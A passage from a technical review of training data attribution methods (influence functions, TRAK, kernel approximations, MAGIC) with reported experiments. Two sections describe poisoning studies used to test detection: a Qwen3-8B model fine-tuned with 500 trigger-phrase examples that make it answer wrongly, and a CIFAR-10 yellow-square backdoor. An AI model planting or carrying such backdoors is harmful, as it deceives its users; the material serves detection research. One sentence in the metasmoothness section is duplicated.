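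The results don't contradict the high correlations with the PBRF, which Bae and colleagues computed after retraining for half the original number of epochs, because the two groups trained on different objectives. The PBRF objective penalizes changes in the network's predictions, so longer training mostly brings the network closer to that objective's minimum. Schioppa and colleagues kept training on the ordinary loss, which has no term that keeps the two runs close to each other. They also object that the PBRF analysis relies on convexity, while their own theory allows a Hessian with negative eigenvalues.

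They suggest using influence scores for short corrections instead. When a model gets a test example wrong, they find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong answer, relabel them, and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this fixed many more errors than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

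### One model or a distribution of models

Training also depends on the random initialization and the order of the data, so retraining on the same dataset usually gives a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The scores might predict the change in the output's mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the example, which measures how far one must shift to become the other.

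The choice can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one point changed the average prediction most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs, so it had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output, and the variance fell when they retrained without those images.

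Distributional attribution predicts the new distribution by training several models on the full dataset and shifting each one by its own estimated response to removing the training data. In this framework, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests average effects. In the infinite-width limit, if outputs start at zero, the random seed does not affect the predictions, so the distribution shrinks to a single value. Distributional attribution is therefore mainly useful for finite networks.

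On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", but the noise can be large. Suppose changing the seed typically changes a test loss by 0.1, and removing an example changes the average loss by 0.001. Measuring that effect with a standard error of half its size would take roughly 80,000 training runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Using the same seed and data order in each pair of runs can reduce the noise, but only if the two runs stay close together, and the experiments by Schioppa and colleagues suggest they may not.

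### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence function without assuming that the loss is convex. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change as we lower the example's weight. Averaged over the choice of batches, and up to a constant factor,

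rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ

where η is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the example. If training settles at a local minimum, r stops changing when Hr = g. When H has an inverse, this gives r = H⁻¹g, which is the influence function. The derivation uses only the minimum that this particular run reached, so it doesn't matter whether there are others.

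The theorem requires that the learning rate shrink at a suitable rate, that training approach the minimum quickly enough, and that the example's gradient at the minimum have no component in directions where the loss is flat. The response may still have a component in those directions. This component depends on the history of training, and the influence function leaves it out. For generalized linear models, it is always zero. On the UCI Concrete data, it barely affected the predicted changes in a network's output, and the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 90% late in training.

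Another theorem treats the trained parameters as a random draw from a distribution in which parameters with lower training loss are more probable. As the distribution concentrates on the best solutions, shifting each model by its influence function becomes the best small adjustment for a small change in an example's weight. The theorem requires the example's loss to be the same at all of the best solutions.

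Both results concern small changes in a training example's weight, but removing the example is a large change. In a wide network that fits every label, the cold-start prediction changes only when the weight reaches exactly zero, so a correct slope at full weight predicts none of the 1.083 change caused by removal.

In the five-part decomposition, Bae and colleagues would count the missing 1.083 as a warm-start gap, because they switch to a warm start before they linearize. If we linearize the cold-start result directly, the same 1.083 is a linearization error, and extra width does not reduce it. The finding that linearization error is small and falls with width therefore depends partly on the order of these steps.

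### Loss, logit or margin

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a user must choose what behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example, and which kind of retraining the scores should predict. They argue that two methods may rank examples differently, even if both are accurate, because they estimate different quantities.

To test this, they trained a logistic regression with a small penalty on 20,000 FashionMNIST images of clothing. This model has a single minimum, so they could compute the different quantities almost exactly. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images and changed one choice at a time. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

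| Choice | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a weight increase of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a weight increase of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and five | 0.957 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

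A logit is the model's raw output for a class, before the softmax. The last row shows almost no relation between the rankings from one gradient step and those from the inverse-Hessian formula, although both start from the same model and use the same training gradients. Someone who switches from gradient similarity to influence functions to get a better approximation may therefore end up predicting the effect of a different kind of retraining.

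The choice between loss and logit makes little difference in the single-output networks discussed so far. For a fixed test point, squared error falls as the output approaches the label, so both measures rank the examples in the same or reverse order unless the output passes the label. With ten classes, the loss also depends on the other nine logits.

The rows on weight changes help check linear extrapolation. If the training loss is an average, each image has a weight of 0.00005, so an increase of 0.00001 is a fifth of an image's weight, and an increase of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of the image. Even the larger increase mostly preserved the ranking, but at the smaller one only 78% of the effects had the expected sign. One possible reason is that removing an image also changes the number of examples in the average, which slightly alters the relative strength of the penalty and shifts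 every effect on a test image by about the same amount.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the patterns were similar, but the agreement between removal and added weight was close to zero, ranging from −0.052 to 0.060. They attribute this to the two changes being different interventions. The non-convergence gap could also explain it, since further training would move the parameters of a network that has not converged even if the data stayed the same.

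### Choosing a measure for a practical task

In Li and colleagues' practical tests, the best measure of behaviour depended on both the task and the attribution method. They gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on a trusted set. They measured detection of the wrong labels by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.2. TracIn, which adds up products of training and test gradients from several checkpoints, scored 0.349 with the loss and 0.602 with the logit of the correct class. An iterative version of influence functions did better with the loss (0.535) than with the logit (0.421).

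They removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retrained the network from scratch. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.06 points when it used the loss. The choice between logit and loss therefore affected the result of cold-start retraining as well as the ranking.

They found a larger difference in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The resulting model did so in 80.9% of such cases. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding these 500 examples when it used the logit of the answer, 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response, and 0.104 when it used the loss on the explanation alone, which is no better than random guessing.

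Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the answer logit and retraining reduced the rate of wrong answers to 5.3%. Directly removing the 500 harmful examples reduced it to 5.0%. This is strong evidence that the method found examples responsible for the behaviour. But those examples form a large group with a deliberately planted effect, so the result doesn't show that any single example's score is accurate.

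### Retraining a language model without a grammatical construction

Sindlinger and colleagues also removed groups of examples, but from pretraining data and without planting any first. They compared a model trained on all the data with one trained from the same initialization without the sentences that carried the target. For facts, they removed the sentences for all the chosen facts together, so they needed only one filtered model per text collection. They kept only test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. These cases gave them evidence that the removed sentences mattered, so they could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

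The removal worked better for grammar than for facts. It reduced the largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative context, from 86% to 54%. Accuracy on facts fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts in one collection of text and 261 in another.

They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. The share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the target was, for the best of three methods:

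| Target | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 51% |
| Words that need a negative context | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

A simple word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly and did as well as the best influence method on "which" questions, but it did worse on the rest. K-FAC, a simpler version of EKFAC, was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Each model came from a single seed, so it is unclear how much these results would vary between training runs.

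These percentages don't measure how well the scores predict leave-one-out effects. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1, which discards differences in size that the influence function needs to estimate the effect of removing a text. They think this scaling also favoured very short texts that mention one of the names in a fact. The test also counts a sentence as a miss if it lacks the target, even if removing it would have changed the model's answer.

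Some of these apparent misses may actually influence the model. For reflexives, a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn to match "himself" to "the boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues, who studied indirect sentences like this for 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

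## Building a kernel from the trained network's own gradients

Most practical networks learn features, so their initial kernel describes them poorly. A common compromise is to compute the kernel from the trained network's gradients and apply the linear-model formulas as if that kernel had been fixed throughout training. The best-known such method is TRAK ("Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel"), where the after kernel is the empirical NTK at the end of training.

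### What a kernel taken after training gives up

At infinite width, the network is linear in its parameters, and its kernel does not depend on the training data. A finite-width network is still roughly linear close to its trained parameters, so the formulas for leverage and the Newton step can describe small changes using a kernel computed after training. But that kernel depends on the training data, including the example whose removal we want to model.

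A network with three parameters shows why this matters. Let f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where a starts at 1 and b₁ and b₂ start at 0. Train it with squared error and very small steps on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (b · x)(b · x′)

so its value for the pair of training inputs starts at 0. Small steps keep a² − b₁² − b₂² constant, and training ends at a = √2 and b₁ = b₂ = 1/√2. The kernel value for the pair is then 0.5, and each input's kernel value with itself is 2.5.

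Kernel regression with this final kernel predicts x₁ + x₂, which is exactly the trained network's output at every input. Without the second example, the final kernel predicts 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 at (0, 1), but a network retrained from the start never changes b₂, so it outputs 0 there. The final kernel treats the two inputs as similar only because the network trained on both. The initial kernel gives the right answer here, though for real networks it is often a much worse predictor.

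One way to use a final kernel is to fit a new kernel regression to the labels, as in this example. The other, used by TRAK, is to keep the trained network's own errors and estimate how its parameters would respond to the removal. If the network fits the labels exactly under squared error, those errors are zero and this approach would predict no change. With cross-entropy, the errors can become tiny but never reach zero.

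### The TRAK algorithm

Park and colleagues first choose an output that turns classification into logistic regression. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the output is f = log(p/(1 − p)). The cross-entropy loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression with one output, however many classes there are. The algorithm has five steps:

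1. Replace f with its first-order expansion around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose input features are its gradients, with a fixed offset for each example.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a vector φᵢ with only k entries. Inner products between gradients stay approximately the same.
3. Score each training example with the Newton step for logistic regression.
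4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The second step makes the method computationally practical. Park and colleagues used between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions for networks with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. For 300 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions, the random matrix alone would need more than a terabyte, so their code generates its entries as needed instead of storing them. The fifth step helped only on the tasks with more than two classes.

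For a test example z, the full formula in the third step is

score of i = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here Φ stacks the compressed training gradients, R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the leverage. The score estimates the output with example i minus the output without it, so a positive score means that the example helped. The final version drops both R and the leverage denominator:

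score of i = average of [φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ] × average of [1 − pᵢ]

Both averages run over the models.

### Why dropping the leverage made no difference

Park and colleagues tested each part of the formula on networks that tell cats from dogs, using 2,000 dimensions. The linear datamodeling scores (LDS) were:

| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| Final version | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
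| With R and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| With R only | 0.403 |
| Averaging the product instead of each factor | 0.416 |
| Without 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most. Without it, the method only compares gradients, and its LDS is about the same as TracIn's. The leverage denominator has no effect on the final version, although it raises the LDS from 0.403 to 0.430 when the formula includes R.

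Leverage may still matter for single examples. Without damping, the leverages add up to the number of dimensions, so with 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 images the average leverage is 0.2. If most leverages are close to that, the denominator multiplies nearly every score by about 1.25, and the few images that need a larger correction barely affect the LDS.

The averaging may also supply part of the missing correction. Each model trains on about half of the data, but the average of 1 − pᵢ includes the models that never saw example i, which have larger errors on it. This explanation is only an inference from the algorithm, since Park and colleagues justify their design by numerical stability and better handling of duplicates.

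They also tried averaging the models' kernels first and computing the scores from the average, which lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.120. They conclude that the networks behave more like a collection of kernel predictors than like a single one. At infinite width all the kernels would be identical and the order of averaging and scoring would not matter, so the result suggests these networks are far from that limit. However, averaging also changes the regularization. A single compressed kernel has rank 2,000, while the average of many can have full rank. With full rank and no damping, every leverage is 1, which alone could make the scores noisy.

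Other tests support computing the kernel late in training and from the whole network. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.100 when training stopped after one epoch, compared with 0.308 after 25 epochs. Using only the last layer's features lowered the LDS from 0.413 to 0.120.

### TRAK's results in 2023 and since

When it appeared, TRAK was far ahead of other gradient methods. Park and colleagues also compared it with datamodels, which train thousands of networks on random subsets and fit a linear model that predicts their outputs from the examples in each subset. The numbers in brackets show how many trained models each score used:

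| Data | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

With 100 models, TRAK reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI. Datamodels can do better with enough retrained networks, but training that many takes an enormous amount of computation.

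The comparison with influence functions was less fair than it looks, because Park and colleagues computed the influence scores from the last layer only. Including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer too, its LDS on QNLI was 0.195, compared with 0.19 for influence functions. Most of TRAK's lead on that task therefore came from using the whole network's gradients, not from a better formula. Influence functions have since caught up. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA on the same dataset and type of network, although their training setup may have differed.

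TRAK looks weaker on language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), standard TRAK averaged 0.00 when it scored whole documents, and EKFAC averaged 0.06. With other scoring choices, EKFAC reached 1.00, while versions of TRAK without the factor 1 − pᵢ averaged between 0.24 and 0.67. The best of these versions handled each layer separately. These results suggest that how researchers score a text can matter as much as which method they choose.

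Researchers still use TRAK for comparison. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes it alongside EKFAC and TracIn. But *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, omits TRAK from its main accuracy test on GPT-2, which uses 400 retrained models to compare four other methods.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows the limits of adding up individual scores with an example that has four groups of training data. A model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. The four groups are equally important, so each gets the same score. Groups 1 and 2 therefore have the same total score as groups 1 and 3, even though a model trained on groups 1 and 2 fails and one trained on groups 1 and 3 succeeds.

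### Removing what TRAK finds

Park and colleagues also removed high-scoring examples and retrained, which tests the scores more directly. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million short encyclopedia texts and chose 50 facts the model had learned. TRAK was much better than TracIn at finding the texts that state these facts, but worse than BM25, a standard word-matching search.

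They then removed up to 500 top-ranked texts for each fact and fine-tuned again from the original model. Accuracy on the 50 facts, which had been 100%, fell by 34 percentage points when they removed TRAK's choices, 10 when they removed BM25's, and 12 when they removed the texts labelled as stating the facts. The labelled set was smaller, with 10,780 texts compared with about 18,000 for the others, but BM25's set was as large as TRAK's and removing it lowered accuracy much less.

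TRAK also did well on a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. Removing 400 training pairs chosen by TRAK, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36 on a normalized scale. Removing the same number of nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

These are strong results for a method whose kernel depends on the removed data. But they involve hundreds or thousands of examples at a time, and they show that TRAK picks influential groups, but not that it predicts the size of any single effect.

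### Which approximations cause the errors

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyze the first three steps separately in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. Their theory covers models with fewer parameters than training examples. In it, they compare the effect of a training example on itself, which is usually large, with its effect on an unrelated test example, which is usually small.

In both cases, linearizing the network can cause an error as large as the effect itself. The Newton step adds an error smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of training examples. Compressing d parameters to k dimensions multiplies the large effects by about k/d and the bound on the small ones by √(k/d), so the large effects shrink more than the bound does. If k is too small, the two kinds of effect become impossible to tell apart.

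They checked this on simulated data with three classes and 200 parameters. The table compares the weakest of the large effects (their 5th percentile) with the strongest of the small ones (their 95th percentile):

| Calculation | Weak end of large effects | Strong end of small effects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearized model | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
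| Newton step added | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Compressed to 75% | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Compressed to 50% | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 25% | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearization makes both kinds of effect 60% to 80% too large in these rows, but the two kinds remain distinct. Compression to a quarter of the dimensions makes them overlap.

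Linearization, the Newton step and compression do not preserve exact rankings. Tong and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 1,800 parameters on CIFAR-10 and ranked 100 training images by their effect on each of 100 unrelated test images. After linearization and the Newton step, the top-ranked image was correct for 75 of the test images. With compression to 900 dimensions it was correct for 44, and with 450 dimensions for 26. At 450 dimensions, the top half of the ranking contained 59% of the images that belonged there, compared with 50% for random guessing. The advantage over guessing was larger for the top-ranked image, which guessing would get right for only one test image in 100.

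In theory, averaging complete scores over M models helps because Mk can replace k in the condition for keeping large and small effects apart. TRAK instead averages the two factors of the score separately, and Tong and colleagues show that this leaves an error in the size of the scores that more models do not remove. Park and colleagues found that separate averaging gave the higher LDS, so it is better for ranking but worse for estimating magnitudes.

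The theory's implications for large networks are less clear. For mT5-small, Park and colleagues kept 4,000 dimensions out of 300 million, or about 0.001%, and the scores still identified texts whose removal mattered. One possible reason is that the theory assumes gradients vary by similar amounts in every direction. If real gradients vary mostly in a few directions, compression loses much less information.

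The favourable result for the Newton step also applies more narrowly than it seems. The theory's bounds on gradients and curvature make every leverage approach zero as n grows, which excludes networks that nearly fit each individual label, where the leverage correction matters most. The large linearization error may not carry over to very wide networks either, since a network in the kernel regime gets closer to linear as it widens. Tong and colleagues sketch a version with a ridge penalty for models with more parameters than examples but leave the full theory for future work.

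### Explaining a prediction is not predicting a removal

Another line of work uses the final kernel to split a prediction into contributions from the training examples. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) list properties that these contributions should have. One is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. They prove that a contribution with these properties must be the training example's weight multiplied by its kernel similarity to the test input. Influence functions have this form, TracIn is a natural extension of it, and the kernel can be the NTK.

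In kernel regression, the simplest such split is βᵢK(xᵢ, x). In the two-point example with λ = 1/3, it gives the first point a contribution of 0.541 and the second zero, although removing the second point changes the prediction. The exact effect of removing a point is also a weight times a similarity, but that similarity depends on the other training points. The form of a score therefore doesn't show whether it measures a point's share of the prediction or the effect of removing that point.

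Another property in the paper, efficiency, does distinguish the simple split from the removal effects. It requires the contributions to add up to the prediction. The simple split adds up to 0.541, which is the prediction, while the two removal effects add up to 0.650. Tsai and colleagues therefore describe a sensible way to divide up a prediction, but a method for predicting the effect of retraining should not be required to satisfy efficiency.

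*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely a kernel model can follow a trained network. The researchers computed an approximate empirical NTK from the trained network's gradients, scaled it so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and fitted a linear classifier to the kernel values using the original training labels. They used Kendall's τ to compare the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.776, so the two models put about 89% of pairs of test images in the same order. The kernel model's test accuracy was never more than 2.2 percentage points below the network's.

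Compression made the kernel practical to compute and reduced agreement only slightly. For the ResNet18, the full kernel took 389 hours to compute, while a version compressed to 10,240 dimensions took just over one hour and lowered τ from 0.776 to 0.737.

Their next experiment shows that agreement with a network's outputs is a poor guide to tracing them back to data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to a target class, so that the network would give the target label to any image with the square. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were. Some of the results were:

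| Kernel | Agreement on clean images (τ) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradients, scaled | 0.643 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Final gradients, unscaled | 0.344 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Last-layer features | 0.552 | 1.65% | 50.61% |

The unscaled gradient kernel agreed least with the network but traced the poisoned images almost perfectly, while the last-layer kernel agreed better but was nearly useless for tracing. The tracing test was easy because every poisoned image had the same conspicuous mark. Engel and colleagues did not check the contributions the kernels assigned to training images by retraining the network without those images.

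Engel and colleagues also found that no small set of training images dominated a prediction, and they warn that showing only the top few can mislead. TRAK's last step, however, relies on the assumption that each prediction depends on few examples, because earlier datamodels had often given that result. The two findings are compatible because thousands of similar images can each contribute a little to a prediction. Removing most of them would then change nothing, since the rest would still support the same prediction. Engel and colleagues also think their scaling of the kernel spreads the contributions more evenly.

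### A trained kernel for superconductors

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* applies the same idea to a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone. The network's mean error was 2.11 K. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 K with the trained kernel and 21.7 K with the initial kernel.

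This is good evidence that training improved the kernel, though the gap is probably exaggerated. The mean temperature was 17.5 K, so predicting zero for every material would give a smaller error than the initial kernel did. A large enough ridge parameter pushes every prediction towards zero, so better tuning should have reduced the initial kernel's error to about 17.5 K or less.

The trained kernel also places related materials close together. One neighbour of CeCoIn₅ is YbRh₂Si₂, which shares none of its elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were much heavier than usual, and nobody had given the network this information. Physicists looking for related compounds may find these groupings more useful than attribution.

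However, closeness in this kernel may not indicate influence. The kernel appears in the influence function as K(K + λI)⁻¹. If λ is small, this matrix gives nearly the same weight to a direction with an eigenvalue of 10⁹ as to one with an eigenvalue of 10⁶, whereas the squared distances give the first a thousand times as much weight. Two directions account for 92% of the variation in the distances, so materials can be close while differing in many other directions that matter for influence. The distances also leave out the training errors, which the influence function depends on. Retraining without a few dozen compounds would show whether a material's near neighbours are the ones that determine its predicted temperature.

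## Changing the training so that attributions predict retraining

Kernel methods replace the training run with a simpler model and calculate how that model would behave if a training example were removed. Another approach differentiates the real training run step by step. It needs no kernel or inverse Hessian, and the derivative is exact. But the derivative predicts retraining well only if the result of training changes smoothly with small changes in the data, which it doesn't under many standard training recipes. This approach therefore involves changing the training as well as the attribution method.

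### Differentiating through a whole run

The method gives every training example a weight that multiplies its loss at each step, and fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. The trained model's output on a test example then depends only on these weights. The method computes the derivative of this output with respect to each weight when all the weights equal 1. Some papers call this derivative the exact influence function, although it involves no inverse Hessian.

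For plain gradient descent, the computation starts at the end of training, with the gradient Δ of the test output with respect to the final parameters. Going back one step multiplies it by one factor:

Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ₊₁

Here η is the learning rate and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. That step also adds −η∇L(zᵢ) · Δₜ₊₁ to the slope for each example zᵢ in the batch. Wang, Song and colleagues used the same factors to follow one example's effect through training. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the training examples, but for only one test output.

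The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few checkpoints and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. For a run of 1,024 steps, repeatedly splitting the run in two requires storing roughly 20 states and making 11 passes through training. Splitting it into 32 parts each time requires roughly 64 states but only three passes.

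### A correct derivative can predict badly

Suppose that lowering an example's weight by a fraction s changes the output by

s + 0.05 sin(100s)

Suppose that reducing a training example's weight by a fraction s changes the model's output by s + 0.05 sin(100s). Removing the example entirely (s = 1) changes the output by 0.97. The sine term never contributes more than 0.05, so the curve is nearly a straight line with small ripples. But the exact derivative at s = 0 predicts a change of 6, and starting from a slightly different weight could give any slope between −4 and 6. If we replace sin(100s) with sin(2s), the ripples disappear, and the derivative predicts 1.1 when the true change is 1.05.

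Training can produce ripples like these when later steps amplify tiny differences, as happened in the experiments by Schioppa and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of standard training routines were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training setup.

They therefore introduced metasmoothness, which measures how steadily the result of training responds to small changes in the data. Measuring it takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change, and one with twice that change. Each parameter scores +1 if the second half of the change moves it in the same direction as the first half, and −1 if it doesn't. Metasmoothness is the average of these scores, weighted by how far each parameter's value in the third run is from its value in the first. If a model's two parameters go from 0 to 2 to 5 and from 0 to 3 to 2 across the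 three runs, its metasmoothness is (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43.

A network can be perfectly metasmooth and still have the leverage error, because metasmoothness detects oscillations but not steady curvature. In the kernel regime with a ridge penalty, lowering one example's weight moves all the parameters along one fixed direction, so metasmoothness is exactly 1 whatever the example's leverage. Yet in the two-point example with λ = 1/3, the slope captures only 42% of the effect.

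### Wider layers and smaller outputs

Engstrom and colleagues measured metasmoothness for many versions of a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. They changed the pixels of 1,000 training images instead of the images' weights, so the results may not carry over exactly to removals. Standard recipes were not metasmooth. Three changes consistently helped:

- making the network wider
- placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values across the batch, before the nonlinearity instead of after it
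- scaling down the network's final outputs

Metasmooth recipes gave slightly lower accuracy, with one reaching 92.4% compared with 92.8% for a standard recipe. Metasmoothness also strongly predicted how much following the derivatives could raise a network's validation loss, so it does seem to identify recipes with informative derivatives.

A move towards the kernel regime may not explain why these changes work, even though greater width is one of them. Scaling down the network's outputs should move it away from that regime, according to the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. Greater width doesn't guarantee kernel behaviour either, because a wide classifier with a retuned learning rate can keep learning features.

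Another possible explanation, which would not require a fixed kernel, is that the changes stop training from amplifying small differences. If η times the curvature in some direction is 2.1, each step multiplies a difference in that direction by −1.1, and 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. If the product is between 0 and 2, the difference shrinks. Dividing the outputs by 8 divides the Gauss-Newton curvature by roughly 64 at the start of training, which should help keep the product below 2.

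Width helps attribution in practice, but the mechanism is unknown. Engstrom and colleagues did not test the kernel explanation, and they leave the connection between metasmoothness and numerical stability to future work. A good start would be to compare how far the empirical NTK drifts under metasmooth and standard training recipes.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to attribute predictions to training data. It predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their slopes and reversing the sign. Retraining uses the same initialization and data order. The ResNet-9 recipe makes the network 2.5 times wider and multiplies its final outputs by 0.04.

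With a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and influence functions computed with EKFAC. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions using LoRA, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas the other two methods' scores were not of the right order of magnitude.

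The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the test repeats the exact training run that MAGIC differentiates, and that run uses a recipe chosen to make MAGIC's derivatives informative. TRAK instead averages over several models. Still, the rise from 0.25 to 0.96 is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom plot this decline for removals of up to 20%. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC's LDS for a ResNet-9 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share of images removed rose from 1% to 5%. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both percentages.

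These results also suggest that the leverage error is small for most examples in these runs. If typical leverages were large, MAGIC would consistently underestimate the changes in loss. A few unusual images could still have badly wrong scores.

The main drawback is that each test example needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model once. The 50 test images in the CIFAR-10 experiment therefore required as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. TRAK and EKFAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single test example, but they need little extra computation for each additional one.

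### Single examples and higher derivatives

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a related first-order method on the harder task of predicting the effect of removing one example from one training step. They did not test MAGIC. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the Spearman correlation with retraining was 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.001, 0.51 at 0.0001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. For a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.67 as the learning rate fell from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

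Scores were also more accurate for examples seen near the end of training, when fewer steps remained for errors to build up. A lower learning rate may help partly because the network learns less in the same number of steps, which would make these results less encouraging than they look.

The formula must also match the optimizer. The networks were trained with AdamW. When Deng and colleagues used a formula for plain gradient descent, the MNIST correlation at the lowest learning rate fell from 0.79 to 0.53. MAGIC avoids this mismatch by differentiating the optimizer's actual updates.

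Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects to relying on first derivatives at all. Keeping their error small usually means altering the training significantly, and tests on random removals can hide failures on groups of closely related examples. Gunn proposes using higher derivatives as well. The kernel formulas show how this could help. When a point with leverage h loses a fraction s of its weight, the earlier formula for the share of the full effect expands to

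(1 − h)(s + hs² + h²s³ + …)

The first r terms therefore capture a share 1 − hʳ of the effect of removal. With the leverage of 7/12 from the two-point example, one term captures 42%, two capture 66% and four capture 88%. With a leverage of 0.98, even ten terms capture only 18%.

Gunn proves that the prediction error can be made as small as desired, though the computation required grows roughly with the inverse square of the error. The proof assumes that the terms of the series shrink fast enough, which they don't when leverage is close to 1. So far, Gunn has checked this assumption only in minimal experiments with a very small language model.

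### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

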